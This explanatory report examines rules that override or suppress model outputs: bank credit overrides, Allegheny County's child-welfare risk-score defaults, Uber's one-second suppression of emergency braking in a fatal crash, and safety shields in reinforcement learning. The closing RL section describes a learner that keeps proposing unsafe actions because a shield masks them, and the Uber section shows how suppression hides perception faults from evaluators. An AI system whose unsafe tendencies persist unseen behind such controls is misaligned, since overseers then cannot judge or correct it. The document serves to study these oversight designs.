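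International standards are stricter for banks that use their own ratings to determine how much capital they must hold. The Basel rules, published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), state that "banks must identify overrides and separately track their performance". This is better than limiting the override rate, because performance can show whether the model or the person was right. The rules also require banks to monitor cases where someone altered the model's inputs or excluded a variable, which addresses the worry in federal probation that officers would change their answers if they could not override the level. When people review a model's ratings, the bank must also make credible efforts to improve the model, so it cannot rely on review alone.

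However, the Basel passage on overrides concerns human judgment, as the 2011 guidance did. Of these texts, only the withdrawn 1997 bulletin explicitly counted management's own rules as overrides and asked banks to measure how they performed. A bank could therefore meet the Basel requirement for every decision its loan officers change without ever testing the rules in its software.

In November 2026 the OCC partly filled the gap for newer systems with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for examiners evaluating how banks use AI, mainly generative AI and agents. The title is the US government's current term for AI. The framework treats rules differently from the April definition, because it suggests classifying systems by the possible consequences of failure and the amount of human oversight, not by technical sophistication. For example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions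 could present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafts (OCC, 2026).

The framework also suggests that monitoring may need to cover rare events that could cause serious harm as well as average performance, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). The framework creates no new obligations, so banks can largely decide whether to apply this approach to the rules around their credit scores.

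## Child welfare screening in Allegheny County: a mandatory rule with a supervisor's exception

When a model gives a family a high enough risk score, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, investigates by default, and staff need a supervisor's approval to do anything else. This rule makes the model's output harder for people to reverse, whereas the rules in the earlier cases mostly replaced what a model recommended. It could therefore enforce the model's mistakes. During the model's first year of use, a technical fault gave staff wrong scores, and researchers later checked how staff had responded.

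### From a phone call to a score

According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019), the county's hotline received 15,768 reports of suspected abuse or neglect in 2017. State law requires the county to investigate allegations of abuse. The other 11,751 reports concerned problems such as neglect, truancy or a parent's drug use, and the county could investigate or dismiss them. A call screener gathers the facts and makes a recommendation, and a supervisor decides.

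Since August 2016, staff have also had a score from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. This is a statistical model that uses county records such as earlier reports, jail bookings and juvenile probation. Its first version made two predictions for each child:

- the probability that a judge would remove the child from home within two years if the county investigated
- the probability of a new report within two years if the county dismissed this one

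The software turned each probability into a score from 1 to 20, each covering one-twentieth of the children in the historical data. The screener saw only the highest score among the children on the report. The second version, launched in November 2018, predicts only removal, because the county found that new reports were less closely related to serious abuse. Its AUC was 0.76, compared with 0.70 for the first version's removal prediction.

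Removal is a judge's decision rather than a measure of harm, so the county compared the first version's scores with hospital records. Of the children with a removal score of 20, 0.65% went to the hospital for self-inflicted injuries, compared with 0.03% of those with a score of 1.

### Defaults at both ends of the scale

The first version labeled a report a "mandatory screen-in" if any child had a removal score of 18 or more. The county chose this threshold to include as many children at heightened risk of fatal or near-fatal injuries as possible. Despite the label, a supervisor could override the default and dismiss the report by giving a written justification. The second version added an age condition and a default for low scores, which the county later expanded.

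| | August 2016 | November 2018 | October 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate by default | Removal score of 18 or more | Score of 18 or more and a child under 16 | No change |
| Dismiss by default | No such rule | Score of 10 or less and every child at least 12 | Score of 12 or less and every child at least 7 |

The score is the raw output, and the decision to investigate or dismiss is the final output. Each rule turns an extreme score into a default decision, and a supervisor's exception is a discretionary override. When neither rule applies, staff see the score and decide freely. When one does, the second version shows them "High-Risk Protocol" or "Low-Risk Protocol" instead of the score, so they can't tell an 18 from a 20.

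Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2023), in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County*, counted 20,114 children, some more than once, on reports that the county was free to dismiss between October 2019 and October 2020. The high-risk rule covered 25% of the 20,114 and the low-risk rule covered 9%.

The 25% is higher than the roughly 15% of children that scores of 18 to 20 should cover, partly because every child on a report gets the highest score of any child on it. If each child independently had a 15% chance of scoring 18 or more, a report on three children would have a 39% chance of reaching the threshold. The real effect is smaller because siblings share much of their family's record and tend to have similar scores.

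### A fault that changed the scores

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied what happened when the software displayed wrong scores. Some queries to the county's live database wrongly returned zero, so the model could score a family with several earlier reports as if it had none. Some facts also changed after the call, such as who the suspected perpetrator was. The researchers recalculated each score from the corrected data and compared it with the score staff had seen. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right, but some were more than 12 points too low.

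The fault created a natural experiment because it changed the displayed score without changing anything about the family. Two families could both have a displayed score of 13 when one should have had a 19. If staff relied only on the displayed score, they would investigate both kinds of family equally often.

The analysis covers 11,802 reports. It excludes reports that the law required the county to investigate and reports about families already under investigation, because staff had no choice to make about them.

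| Reports | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| All reports labeled mandatory | 66% |
| Reports labeled mandatory by mistake | 57% |
| Displayed score of 11 to 15, correct score higher | Almost 60% |
| Displayed score of 11 to 15, correct score the same or lower | About 30% |

Staff were more likely to dismiss a "mandatory" report if the label was wrong, and about twice as likely to investigate a family with a middling score if the score was too low. They investigated families who should have had the mandatory label at roughly the same rate whatever score they saw, even if it was more than 12 points too low.

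Investigators' findings suggest that this extra attention was justified. Investigators never see the score, so it could not directly influence their conclusions. Among investigated families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the county provided services to more than half of those whose scores were too low, but to only 15% of the rest.

Staff were less successful with scores that were too high. Except in the top range, they investigated families with overstated scores about as often as families whose scores were correct.

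### The same errors under a strict rule

Of every 100 reports labeled mandatory by mistake, staff investigated 57 and dismissed 43. Under a rule with no exceptions, they would have followed the displayed score and investigated all 100 families. The county seems to investigate about as many reports as its resources allow, so some of the 43 extra investigations might have come at the expense of children in more danger.

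The effect of scores that were too low would depend on whether strict rules covered only high scores or low scores too. A strict mandatory rule would not have applied to a family whose correct score was 19 but whose displayed score was 6, so staff could still have chosen to investigate. They did investigate about 70% of the families who should have had the label. But if the county had also had a strict rule for dismissing low scores, it would have closed such a report automatically, even if the caller had described something alarming.

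Some of the exceptions may still have been unwise. Staff dismissed 34% of reports labeled mandatory, including many with correct labels, and a strict rule would have required investigating those too. Whether that would have been better depends partly on how the harm of missing a child in danger compares with the harm of a needless investigation.

### Catching an error or ignoring the score

De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that people can catch a model's errors, but the results could have another explanation. Even if the staff had never looked at the score and had relied only on the call and the family's records, their decisions would still have matched the correct score better than the wrong one, because the correct score depends on many of the same records.

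The staff gave the tool some weight. Among reports whose correct score called for the mandatory label, the share they investigated rose from 58% before the launch to 71% afterward, with a sharp jump in the month of the launch. The label probably influenced them even when it was wrong. They investigated 57% of the wrongly labeled reports, compared with 47% of reports that the tool rated "high" without the label, although the second figure covers a somewhat different period.

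More recent evidence suggests that caseworkers use scores selectively. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analyzed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores but disregarded middle scores, and they seldom changed a decision to match the score. When they disagreed with a score, they said the algorithm put too much weight on the past and lacked context.

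Staff who ignore the scores avoid being misled by a faulty one about as well as staff who notice the error, but they also lose the benefit of the correct scores. The case for exceptions is therefore strongest if staff give more weight to good scores than to bad ones, and the Allegheny data offer some evidence that they do.

Staff were also well placed to catch these errors because they could hear the caller's account, look up the correct records in a separate system, and draw on what they had learned from making these decisions before the tool existed. A supervisor who saw only the score could not have caught any of them. De-Arteaga and colleagues question whether people hired later would do as well as the existing staff.

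The staff's exceptions limited the damage from the fault but did not identify it. In an early 2017 survey, nearly three-quarters of screeners said they occasionally saw a score that seemed inaccurate, and another 11% said they often did. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services later wrote that the original design should have included automatic detection of unusual input data.

### How often supervisors made exceptions

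From December 2016 to November 2018, the county investigated 61% of the reports labeled mandatory, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019). Supervisors therefore made exceptions for the other 39%. This exception rate is somewhat higher than the one in the 2020 study, which covers a shorter period and leaves out some kinds of reports.

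Many of these exceptions involved older children and allegations that screeners did not consider abuse or neglect. The county replied that these children were at high risk, including from self-harm, and cited its hospital data. But it added that services outside the child welfare system might suit them better. A supervisor could therefore be right to decide against an investigation even when the model had predicted the risk correctly.

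Between October 2019 and October 2020, supervisors made exceptions for only 928 of the 5,113 children covered by the high-risk rule, or 18%. The rule no longer covered reports on which every child was 16 or older, which probably removed some of the cases supervisors had disputed most. In July 2019 the county had also started investigating nearly all new reports about families with an open case, whatever their score. The lower exception rate therefore does not show that supervisors had become twice as willing to trust the tool. After adjusting for the July 2019 change and other differences, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince estimate that the county investigated 77% of high-risk children, compared with 56% of similar children before it had any tool.

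### What happened to the children

Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince also followed the children for 180 days.

| Group | Children | New report | Removed from home |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk, investigated by default | 4,185 | 39.6% | 9.3% |
| High-risk, dismissed as an exception | 928 | 36.4% | 2.8% |
| Low-risk, dismissed by default | 1,402 | 17.3% | 0.3% |
| Low-risk, investigated as an exception | 339 | 18.6% | 2.7% |

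About 26 of the 928 high-risk children whose reports supervisors dismissed were later removed from home, less than a third of the rate among high-risk children whom the county investigated. Investigations often lead to removal, so dismissing a report makes removal less likely even if the child is in danger. Because of this form of the selective labels problem, the lower rate does not establish that supervisors chose well.

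New reports are a fairer test because they come from the community, and the people who make them may not know what the county decided. Of the children whose reports supervisors dismissed, 36.4% were reported again, compared with 39.6% of those the county investigated. By this measure, the children whose reports were dismissed were only slightly safer. However, the county had dropped new reports from the model because they were a poor guide to serious abuse.

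Before the county adopted the tool, staff dismissed reports on 3,399 children who would have counted as high-risk, and judges removed 7.1% of them from their homes within 180 days. Under the rule, the removal rate for dismissed high-risk children fell to 2.8%. The rate fell less among high-risk children whom the county investigated, from 12.4% to 9.3%. The larger drop among dismissed cases suggests that the default led staff to investigate some endangered children whom they would otherwise have missed. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince warn that they cannot fully separate the tool's effects from those of other policy changes or the pandemic.

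The county could test whether the exceptions are better than strict enforcement by investigating a random sample of the high-risk reports that supervisors want to dismiss and counting how many of those families needed help.

### Racial disparities in scores and decisions

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compares four years of staff decisions with those the tool alone would have produced. The gap between the shares of Black and White children investigated was 9 percentage points under staff decisions and would have been 20 under the tool alone. A later review, *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), summarizes the finding as workers reducing the tool's bias by overriding its errors. According to WNYC's *The Biases Behind Predictive Algorithms for Child Welfare Tracking*, the tool flagged two-thirds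 of Black children and half of all other children for investigation, and workers disagreed with the scores at least a third of the time.

The Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) says that the tool reduces disparities, citing a study by two of the tool's developers, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, and a colleague. They estimated that the tool had cut the gap in investigation rates among the highest-risk reports from 10.6 to 1.8 percentage points. The developers have an interest in the result, but *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment with a risk tool for child protection, also found that giving workers the score reduced racial disparities, in that case among low-risk children.

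The two claims are compatible because they use different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues compared workers who had the tool against the tool alone, while the county compares them against workers who had no tool. Workers could be fairer than the score alone and also be fairer with the score than without it.

The evaluation by Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince points to another difference, which is whether one compares all children or only those with similar scores.

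| | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All children, before the tool | 49.0% | 42.2% | 6.7 |
| All children, 2019–2020 | 56.6% | 43.2% | 13.5 |
| High-risk children, before the tool (adjusted) | 58.7% | 51.6% | 7.1 |
| High-risk children, 2019–2020 (adjusted) | 77.6% | 78.3% | −0.7 |

The gap between Black and White children disappeared among similar high-risk children but doubled among all children. The high-risk rule probably contributed to both results. It made staff treat children with top scores more alike, but it also sent more of those children to investigators, and Black children were more likely to have high scores. Up to the end of 2017, 47% of Black children scored between 15 and 20, compared with 39% of White children.

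An audit that compared only children with the same score would miss the larger gap. Whether that gap is unfair depends on whether the scores reflect real danger equally well for both groups. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince note that nobody knows the true rates of maltreatment.

### Design choices as policy

*The Devil is in the Details*, a 2023 audit by the American Civil Liberties Union and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, argues that technical choices in the tool can function as policy decisions. The threshold of 18 is an example, because lowering it to 17 would put more families under the investigation default without changing any predictions.

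The MacArthur Foundation, which funds both groups, lists three of the audit's objections: risk by association, the collection of too much data, and the lack of any way to amend past data. An example of the first is giving every child on a report the highest score of any child on it. The foundation also notes that the behavioral health data often reveal disabilities. HRDAG (2023) quotes the auditors as writing that such factors cast "permanent suspicion" on families and "offer no means of recourse".

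Some of the county's published answers predate the audit. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services said in 2019 that scores change with the underlying data and that the tool can no longer use a report once the county has deleted it. Unfounded reports were due for deletion after a year and 120 days. However, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince write that since 2015 the county has kept information that the state deletes, partly for future risk assessments, so it is unclear how quickly an old report stops affecting scores. The second version of the tool dropped public benefits data and most behavioral health data, but the county gave inconsistency over time, rather than unfairness, as the reason.

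The county defends the tool mainly by arguing that screening was worse without it. Before the tool, staff investigated 48% of the lowest-risk cases and dismissed about one in four of the highest-risk ones. The county's outside ethics reviewers supported the tool largely because it was more accurate than existing practice. Erin Dalton, the department's director, argued in NCJA's *Child Welfare and AI Debate Mirrors Criminal System's Struggle* that workers should not have to make around 15,000 such decisions a year with "incredibly imperfect information".

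This defense supports giving staff a score, but it does not settle who should be able to challenge one. An Associated Press investigation published by the Pulitzer Center reported that families and their lawyers are not allowed to know the scores. Some records were wrong during the fault. A parent might immediately recognize such an error but would have no way of knowing that it had affected a score, so only the county's staff can catch it before the decision.

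### The tool in 2025 and 2026

The Allegheny County Department of Human Services still uses the tool, and its current web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the tool as supporting professional judgment, not replacing it. The most recent published rules, from 2024, keep the October 2019 thresholds and still allow supervisors to make exceptions. In 2019 the county considered a "stronger approach" to getting staff to follow the defaults. By 2024 its published plans instead included telling screeners which kinds of overrides tend to improve or weaken decisions, and possibly showing them separate scores for different outcomes.

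Feedback of that kind would require recent data on exceptions and their results, but the latest public figures come from 2019 and 2020. The web page also describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years", although the model's documented target is removal from home. A supervisor deciding whether to make an exception needs to know the difference, since a teenager at high risk of removal may need different help from a baby in immediate danger.

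## Uber's test car: a one-second delay on emergency braking

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Operators of these test cars had a few seconds at most to correct the software and got no signal when a rule was holding back the brakes, whereas supervisors in Allegheny County could look up a family's records before departing from a score. The fullest account of the crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transportation accidents.

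### The last six seconds

The car was a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with radar, cameras, lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and its own driving software. It drove itself on mapped routes while an employee in the driver's seat watched the road, ready to take over. The table shows what the software recorded.

| Seconds before impact | Speed | Herzberg classified as | Software's prediction or action |
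|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Vehicle | First detection, by radar |
| 5.2 | 45 mph | Unknown object | Not moving, outside the car's path |
| 4.2 | 45 mph | Vehicle | Not moving, outside the car's path |
| 3.9 | 45 mph | Vehicle | Traveling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 mph | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between not moving and traveling along the next lane |
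| 2.6 | 45 mph | Bicycle | Not moving, outside the car's path |
| 2.5 | 45 mph | Bicycle | Traveling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 44 mph | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path, too late to steer around; "action suppression" begins |
| 0.2 | 40 mph | Bicycle | Action suppression ends; warning sounds; plans a gradual slowdown |
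| 0.02 | 39 mph | | Operator takes the steering wheel |

The car lost a little speed before the warning only because it was approaching a planned right turn.

The software detected Herzberg early but took another 4.4 seconds to calculate that the car would hit her. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was steadily crossing the road. It also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

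### How action suppression worked

Uber's software had two limits on automatic braking. It could not slow the car by more than 7 meters per second squared (m/s²), about 71% of the acceleration due to gravity, and it could not increase the braking by more than 5 m/s² each second. Action suppression applied when avoiding a collision would require exceeding either limit. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical supplement, describes what happened next:

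1. The software held back its planned braking for one second. Meanwhile it checked whether the hazard was real and calculated another path, and the operator could take over.
2. If the hazard remained after one second and braking within the limits could prevent the collision, the car braked as hard as the limits allowed.
3. If braking within the limits could not prevent the collision, the software sounded a warning and began to slow the car gradually. It did not brake hard just to reduce the force of the impact.

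The software planned an emergency maneuver (the raw output), but the car held back emergency braking for a second and then started to slow gradually (the final output). This rule held back an action meant to protect someone, unlike some rules in reinforcement learning, which replace a system's unsafe actions during training.

Step 2 could rarely apply in a real emergency. Suppose a car traveling at 19 meters per second (about 43 mph) has an obstacle 25 meters ahead. It must brake at 7.2 m/s² to stop in time, which is just over the limit, so the software delays braking for one second. By then the obstacle is 6 meters away, and stopping would take 30 m/s², more than three times the maximum police found for the Volvo on that road. Braking within the limits could be enough after the delay only if the danger had eased, for instance because the pedestrian had stepped back.

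Other rules besides the delay also mattered in Tempe. By the time the delay began, the software could no longer prevent the collision within its limits. Without the delay, step 3 would have applied a second earlier, and the car would still not have braked hard. An engineer quoted in UT Austin Radionavigation Lab's *Uber Self-Driving Car That Struck, Killed Pedestrian Wasn’t Set to Stop* estimated that emergency braking could have cut the speed from 43 to 24 mph, giving Herzberg a better chance of survival. But Uber would have had to relax the limit on how quickly braking could increase. Under that limit, the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach full permitted braking and had only 1.2. Starting from no braking, it would have slowed to about 35 mph.

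### Why engineers held back the brakes

Uber told the NTSB that it was worried about false alarms, in which the software detected a hazard that did not exist and the car made an extreme maneuver in response. This concern is reasonable, because a car that stops suddenly for no reason can be hit from behind. Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and other incidents in autonomous mode between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB does not say how many of these followed needless braking. It accepts that briefly suppressing a planned maneuver may be reasonable in a system still under development, but objects to combining this with a design that did not brake when braking could only soften an impact.

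Business Insider reported in November 2018 that, a year earlier, Uber's engineers were asked in a product document to consider "rider-experience metrics" and to allow only one "bad experience" per ride in a planned demonstration. Two days after that document, several engineers announced by email that "it is better to suppress plans with emergency actions in online operation". The timing suggests that comfort also played a part, but the engineers' stated reason was safety. They argued that emergency actions were risky if the operator did not take over in time and other drivers were not paying attention.

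### Fewer jolts from the same perception errors

Action suppression can remove the effects of false alarms without making the software better at recognizing hazards. Suppose the software mistakes a shadow for a person and plans to brake hard, but corrects itself half a second later. Because of the one-second delay, the passengers feel nothing and the operator has nothing to report. Engineers told Business Insider that the software did mistake the shadows of tree branches for obstacles, though Uber denied that its cars stopped for them.

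The next table gives an invented example covering 10,000 miles of driving, in which every false alarm clears within one second.

| | No suppression | Suppression | Suppression after a faulty software update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking requests | 100 | 100 | 300 |
| Justified requests | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Needless hard stops | 98 | 0 | 0 |
| Justified requests held back | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Someone who judges the software by ride quality would see the rule as a perfect improvement and notice no effect from the faulty update. Even the two justified requests may go unnoticed if the operator brakes in time.

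The problem would show up in the number of suppressed braking requests per mile and the share of those requests that proved justified. The number per mile replaces a firing rate because driving does not divide neatly into cases. In the example, suppressed requests triple after the update, from 10 to 30 per 1,000 miles, and the justified share falls from 2% to 0.7%. The NTSB's reports give neither figure for Uber's cars.

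Uber could have estimated the second figure because its cars recorded their sensor data. If the software suppressed a braking request and the car drove on with nothing in its way and no one intervening, the request was a false alarm. When the operator intervened, engineers could have replayed the recording in a simulation. Selective labels are therefore less of a problem when a rule suppresses braking than when the car brakes, because if the car stops in time, no one can observe whether it would have hit something.

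Even if few braking requests were justified, the rule could do more harm than good, because a missed emergency may do far more harm than a needless hard stop. If 2% of requests were justified, the rule would break even when a missed emergency did 49 times as much harm as a needless stop. That ratio is higher if operators would handle most real emergencies anyway. The harm of a needless stop also depends on traffic, and is small on an empty road. *Uber's quest for a "smoother ride" brought them down*, a commentary on the crash, suggests that a car should demand more certainty before braking hard when another vehicle is close behind. That approach would prevent many rear-end crashes while suppressing fewer justified requests than Uber's rule.

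Some false-alarm filters act before the software plans to brake. According to *Savvy* (2024), Tesla said that the radar in one of its cars had treated a truck crossing the road as an overhead sign, which the radar filters out to prevent false braking. A log of suppressed braking requests would not include this case, so engineers would also have to record the objects that the radar filtered out.

### A warning that came too late

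Uber's design relied on the operator to take over in an emergency, but the software did not alert her when it began suppressing the brakes. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* says it did, but the NTSB's final report puts the alert one second later, 0.2 seconds before impact. At 40 mph, the car covered about 12 feet in those 0.2 seconds.

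An alert at the start of the delay would probably not have prevented the crash either. The NTSB's braking figures imply that a driver had to be braking fully by about 2 seconds before impact to stop short of Herzberg, but the delay began only 1.2 seconds before impact. The operator would also have needed time to react. Earlier in the trip, the software warned her that it was about to hand over control, and she took control 3 seconds later. That situation was less urgent, but it suggests how long a handover can take.

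The timing was a design flaw, because the software alerted the operator only once it could no longer prevent the collision within its braking limits. She could brake harder than those limits allowed, but she needed time to notice the danger and move her foot, while the software could act at once. A useful alert would have had to depend on an earlier sign of trouble, such as the repeated changes in Herzberg's classification, which began more than 4 seconds before impact. If such changes were common, operators might have learned to ignore the alerts, but the car could have slowed gently while the classification kept changing.

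An operator watching the road also could not tell from the car's behavior whether it was about to brake or was suppressing the brakes. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) says Uber's operator believed an automatic braking system was active when the company had disabled it. However, the NTSB found that she had been trained and knew how the driving software worked.

### The other causes

The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she looked down toward it for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. She looked down about 6 seconds before impact and looked up about 1 second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and begin a response that prevented the crash.

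The NTSB also blamed Uber's inadequate safety culture for poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and a failure to guard against automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a system that rarely fails. The operator had completed the same route 73 times. Uber had cameras facing its operators but rarely checked the footage. It had no safety division, and about five months before the crash it had cut the number of operators per car from two to one. Fortune (2019) noted that other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two. If the dates in Business Insider's account are right, Uber removed the second operator only weeks before engineers made the car more dependent on the remaining one.

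In *Death By Uber 4*, the human-factors specialist Green objects to naming the operator as the probable cause, because loss of vigilance on such a repetitive route was inevitable. The NTSB's own evidence that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures supports much of this objection. But the operator was also breaking a company rule against using a phone, so the monotony of the job does not fully explain her inattention.

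The NTSB also found that Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs contributed to the crash.

Uber had also switched off the Volvo's factory-installed emergency braking whenever its own software was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no mechanism for prioritizing conflicting commands. Short accounts such as *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) say that emergency braking "was disabled", so readers can confuse this decision with action suppression. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming perfect sensors, and found that its system would have avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other 3.

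An attentive operator or the Volvo system might therefore have prevented the crash. Removing only the one-second delay would not have. The delay still matters for evaluation because it could make the software seem ready for public roads when it could not yet reliably recognize hazards.

### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads after the crash and resumed in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at up to 25 mph. It had shortened the suppression period in stages and then removed it. The car could now brake hard to soften an unavoidable impact and could increase its braking four times as quickly as before. Uber moved its radars to another frequency so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. It also restored the second operator, installed cameras that sounded an alert when the driver looked away for several seconds, and created a separate safety department.

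Uber also addressed the perception problem that suppression had hidden. The software now kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, and accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new version identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and braked in time. The result is encouraging, but Uber ran the test itself, on a crash its engineers had already studied in detail.

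Uber told the NTSB that removing suppression had not increased false hard braking at speeds up to 25 mph. Better perception or the lower speed may explain this. At the old limit of 7 m/s², a car needs about 29 meters to stop from 45 mph but only 9 meters from 25 mph. A phantom obstacle 20 meters ahead would therefore call for emergency braking at 45 mph, Uber's speed in Tempe, but not at 25 mph, its speed in Pittsburgh.

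## Reinforcement learning under a safety shield

A safety shield in reinforcement learning replaces dangerous actions with safe ones, unlike Uber's delay on emergency braking. Its designers can sometimes prove that it works, so it is better justified than the rules for bail, probation or credit. But if the shield operates while a model is still learning, it also affects what the model learns and can cause the errors it hides.

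In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent, or learner, improves by trial and error. At each step it observes the state of its environment, chooses an action and receives a numerical reward. Its way of choosing actions is called its policy. The agent looks for the policy with the highest return, which is the sum of all rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less. It ordinarily has to try an action to learn that the action is bad. This is harmless in a video game, but a robot arm working beside people could injure someone.

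### A checker between the learner and the world

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) puts a checker, called a shield, between the learner and its environment. The learner proposes an action, which is the raw output. The shield passes the action on if it is in a verified safe set and otherwise substitutes a safe one. The executed action is the final output.

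One example is a 100-liter hot-water tank that must never overflow or run dry. The learner opens and closes the inlet valve and tries to keep the heating cost low. To limit wear, the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. An open valve lets in up to 2 liters a second, and at times nothing flows out. If the learner opens the valve at 93 liters, the tank could reach 99 before the valve can close again. At 94 liters it could reach 100, so the shield does not let the learner open the valve above 93.

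Engineers compute the shield before training starts. They write the safety requirement in a formal language and supply a simplified model of the environment. An algorithm then finds every state from which the agent can stay safe indefinitely, even if the environment always produces the worst outcome the model allows. The shield allows an action only if every possible outcome is one of these states, so it can block the agent from opening the valve seconds before an overflow would occur.

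### What the proof covers

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the agent never violates the requirement, during or after training, however little it has learned. They also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible, meaning that it blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the simplified model, that action could lead to a violation whatever the agent did next.

The shield also performed well in experiments. In a driving simulation, the unshielded learner was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded one never crashed and learned faster. In the Atari game *Seaquest*, the shield prevented every violation and left the score about the same.

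The proof has conditions, however:

- The simplified model must cover everything the real environment can do. If the valve sometimes let in 3 liters a second, opening it at 93 liters could add 9 liters and flood the room.
- The shield must know the current state. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that engineers would also have to verify the system's perception. A shield on a car that misjudged a pedestrian's path, as Uber's did, would check each action against the wrong situation.
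- The agent must start in a state from which it can stay safe.
- The written requirement must describe the harm that people want to prevent.

According to Krasowski and colleagues, this method is also limited to small problems, because the time needed to construct a shield grows exponentially with the number of states.

### Why the learner can go on proposing unsafe actions

Let g(s, a) be the action that the environment receives when the learner proposes action a in state s. For a shield with one fixed replacement b(s) in each state:

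- g(s, a) = a if a is safe in s
- g(s, a) = b(s) if a is unsafe in s

The reward and the next state depend only on g(s, a). The expected return from proposing a is therefore

Q(s, a) = E[r(s, g(s, a)) + γV(s′)]

where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, V(s′) is the expected return from then on, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. If two actions are both unsafe, g maps both to b(s), so they have the same Q. They also have the same Q as b(s) itself. The learner earns as much by proposing something dangerous as by proposing the safe replacement.

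If b(s) is the best safe action, every unsafe proposal is therefore also optimal, and training does not discourage it. If another safe action is better, training favors that action, and the learner stops making unsafe proposals as a side effect. The argument also applies to shields that pick the replacement at random, provided the probabilities do not depend on the proposal.

Alshiekh and colleagues show that algorithms that normally find an optimal policy still do so behind a shield, as long as the shield's method of choosing replacement actions doesn't change over time. But the policy is optimal for the environment and the shield together. They accept that the policy may still propose unsafe actions, so they conclude that the shield has to stay on after training.

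### Ten walks past a stairwell

In a hypothetical example, a robot walking down a corridor reaches an open stairwell on its left, where it can go forward or turn left and fall. The shield replaces "left" with "forward", so both proposals take the robot to the end of the corridor, where it receives a reward of 10. A learner that picks at random between equally rewarded actions will propose "left" half the time, however long it trains.

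The table compares this learner with three others. The intervention rate is the share of steps, here visits to the stairwell, at which the shield replaces the learner's proposed action. It equals both the firing rate and the override rate, because this shield fires only when it changes the action.

| Proposes "left" | Passes safely, shield on | Intervention rate | Survives ten visits, shield off |
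|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 1% of the time | 100% | 1% | 90% |
| 50% of the time | 100% | 50% | 0.1% |
| Always | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The 0.1% figure is 0.5 to the tenth power, or 1 in 1,024. With the shield on, all four learners have perfect results, and only the intervention rate distinguishes them.

Suppose the designers subtract 1 from the reward whenever the shield intervenes. Proposing "left" now earns 9, while proposing "forward" still earns 10, so training favors "forward".

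### Penalties and three alternatives

A penalty does not change which safe policy is best, because a policy that never triggers the shield never incurs it. It can still interfere with learning. In one of Alshiekh and colleagues' grid worlds, the only learner to find the best route had no penalty and could give the shield a ranked list of three actions to choose from. A penalty also doesn't guarantee that the learner will stop proposing unsafe actions by the end of training.

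Another remedy is to record the executed action as if the learner had chosen it. In the corridor, the learner then credits every reward to "forward" and gets no data about "left". If it estimates the value of each action, its preference depends on its initial guess for "left". With a guess of 0, it comes to prefer "forward", for which it observes 10, but with a guess of 20, it keeps preferring "left" because no data corrects the guess. The method also conflicts with "on-policy" algorithms, which assume that the current policy chose the actions in the training data. "Off-policy" algorithms can learn from actions chosen in other ways.

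Masking removes the unsafe actions before the learner chooses. Beside the stairwell, it removes "left" and leaves only one action, so the learner doesn't learn to avoid "left", and training provides no signal to change its underlying preference between the two actions. To measure that preference, an evaluator would have to record what the learner would have picked from the full list.

Projection replaces an unsafe action with the nearest safe one, which suits quantities such as speed. If the highest safe speed is 4 meters per second, proposals of 5 and 9 both become 4 and receive the same return, so training doesn't favor either one. A penalty that grows with the size of the correction would lower the return for 9 more than for 5.

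### Intervention rates on a simulated drone

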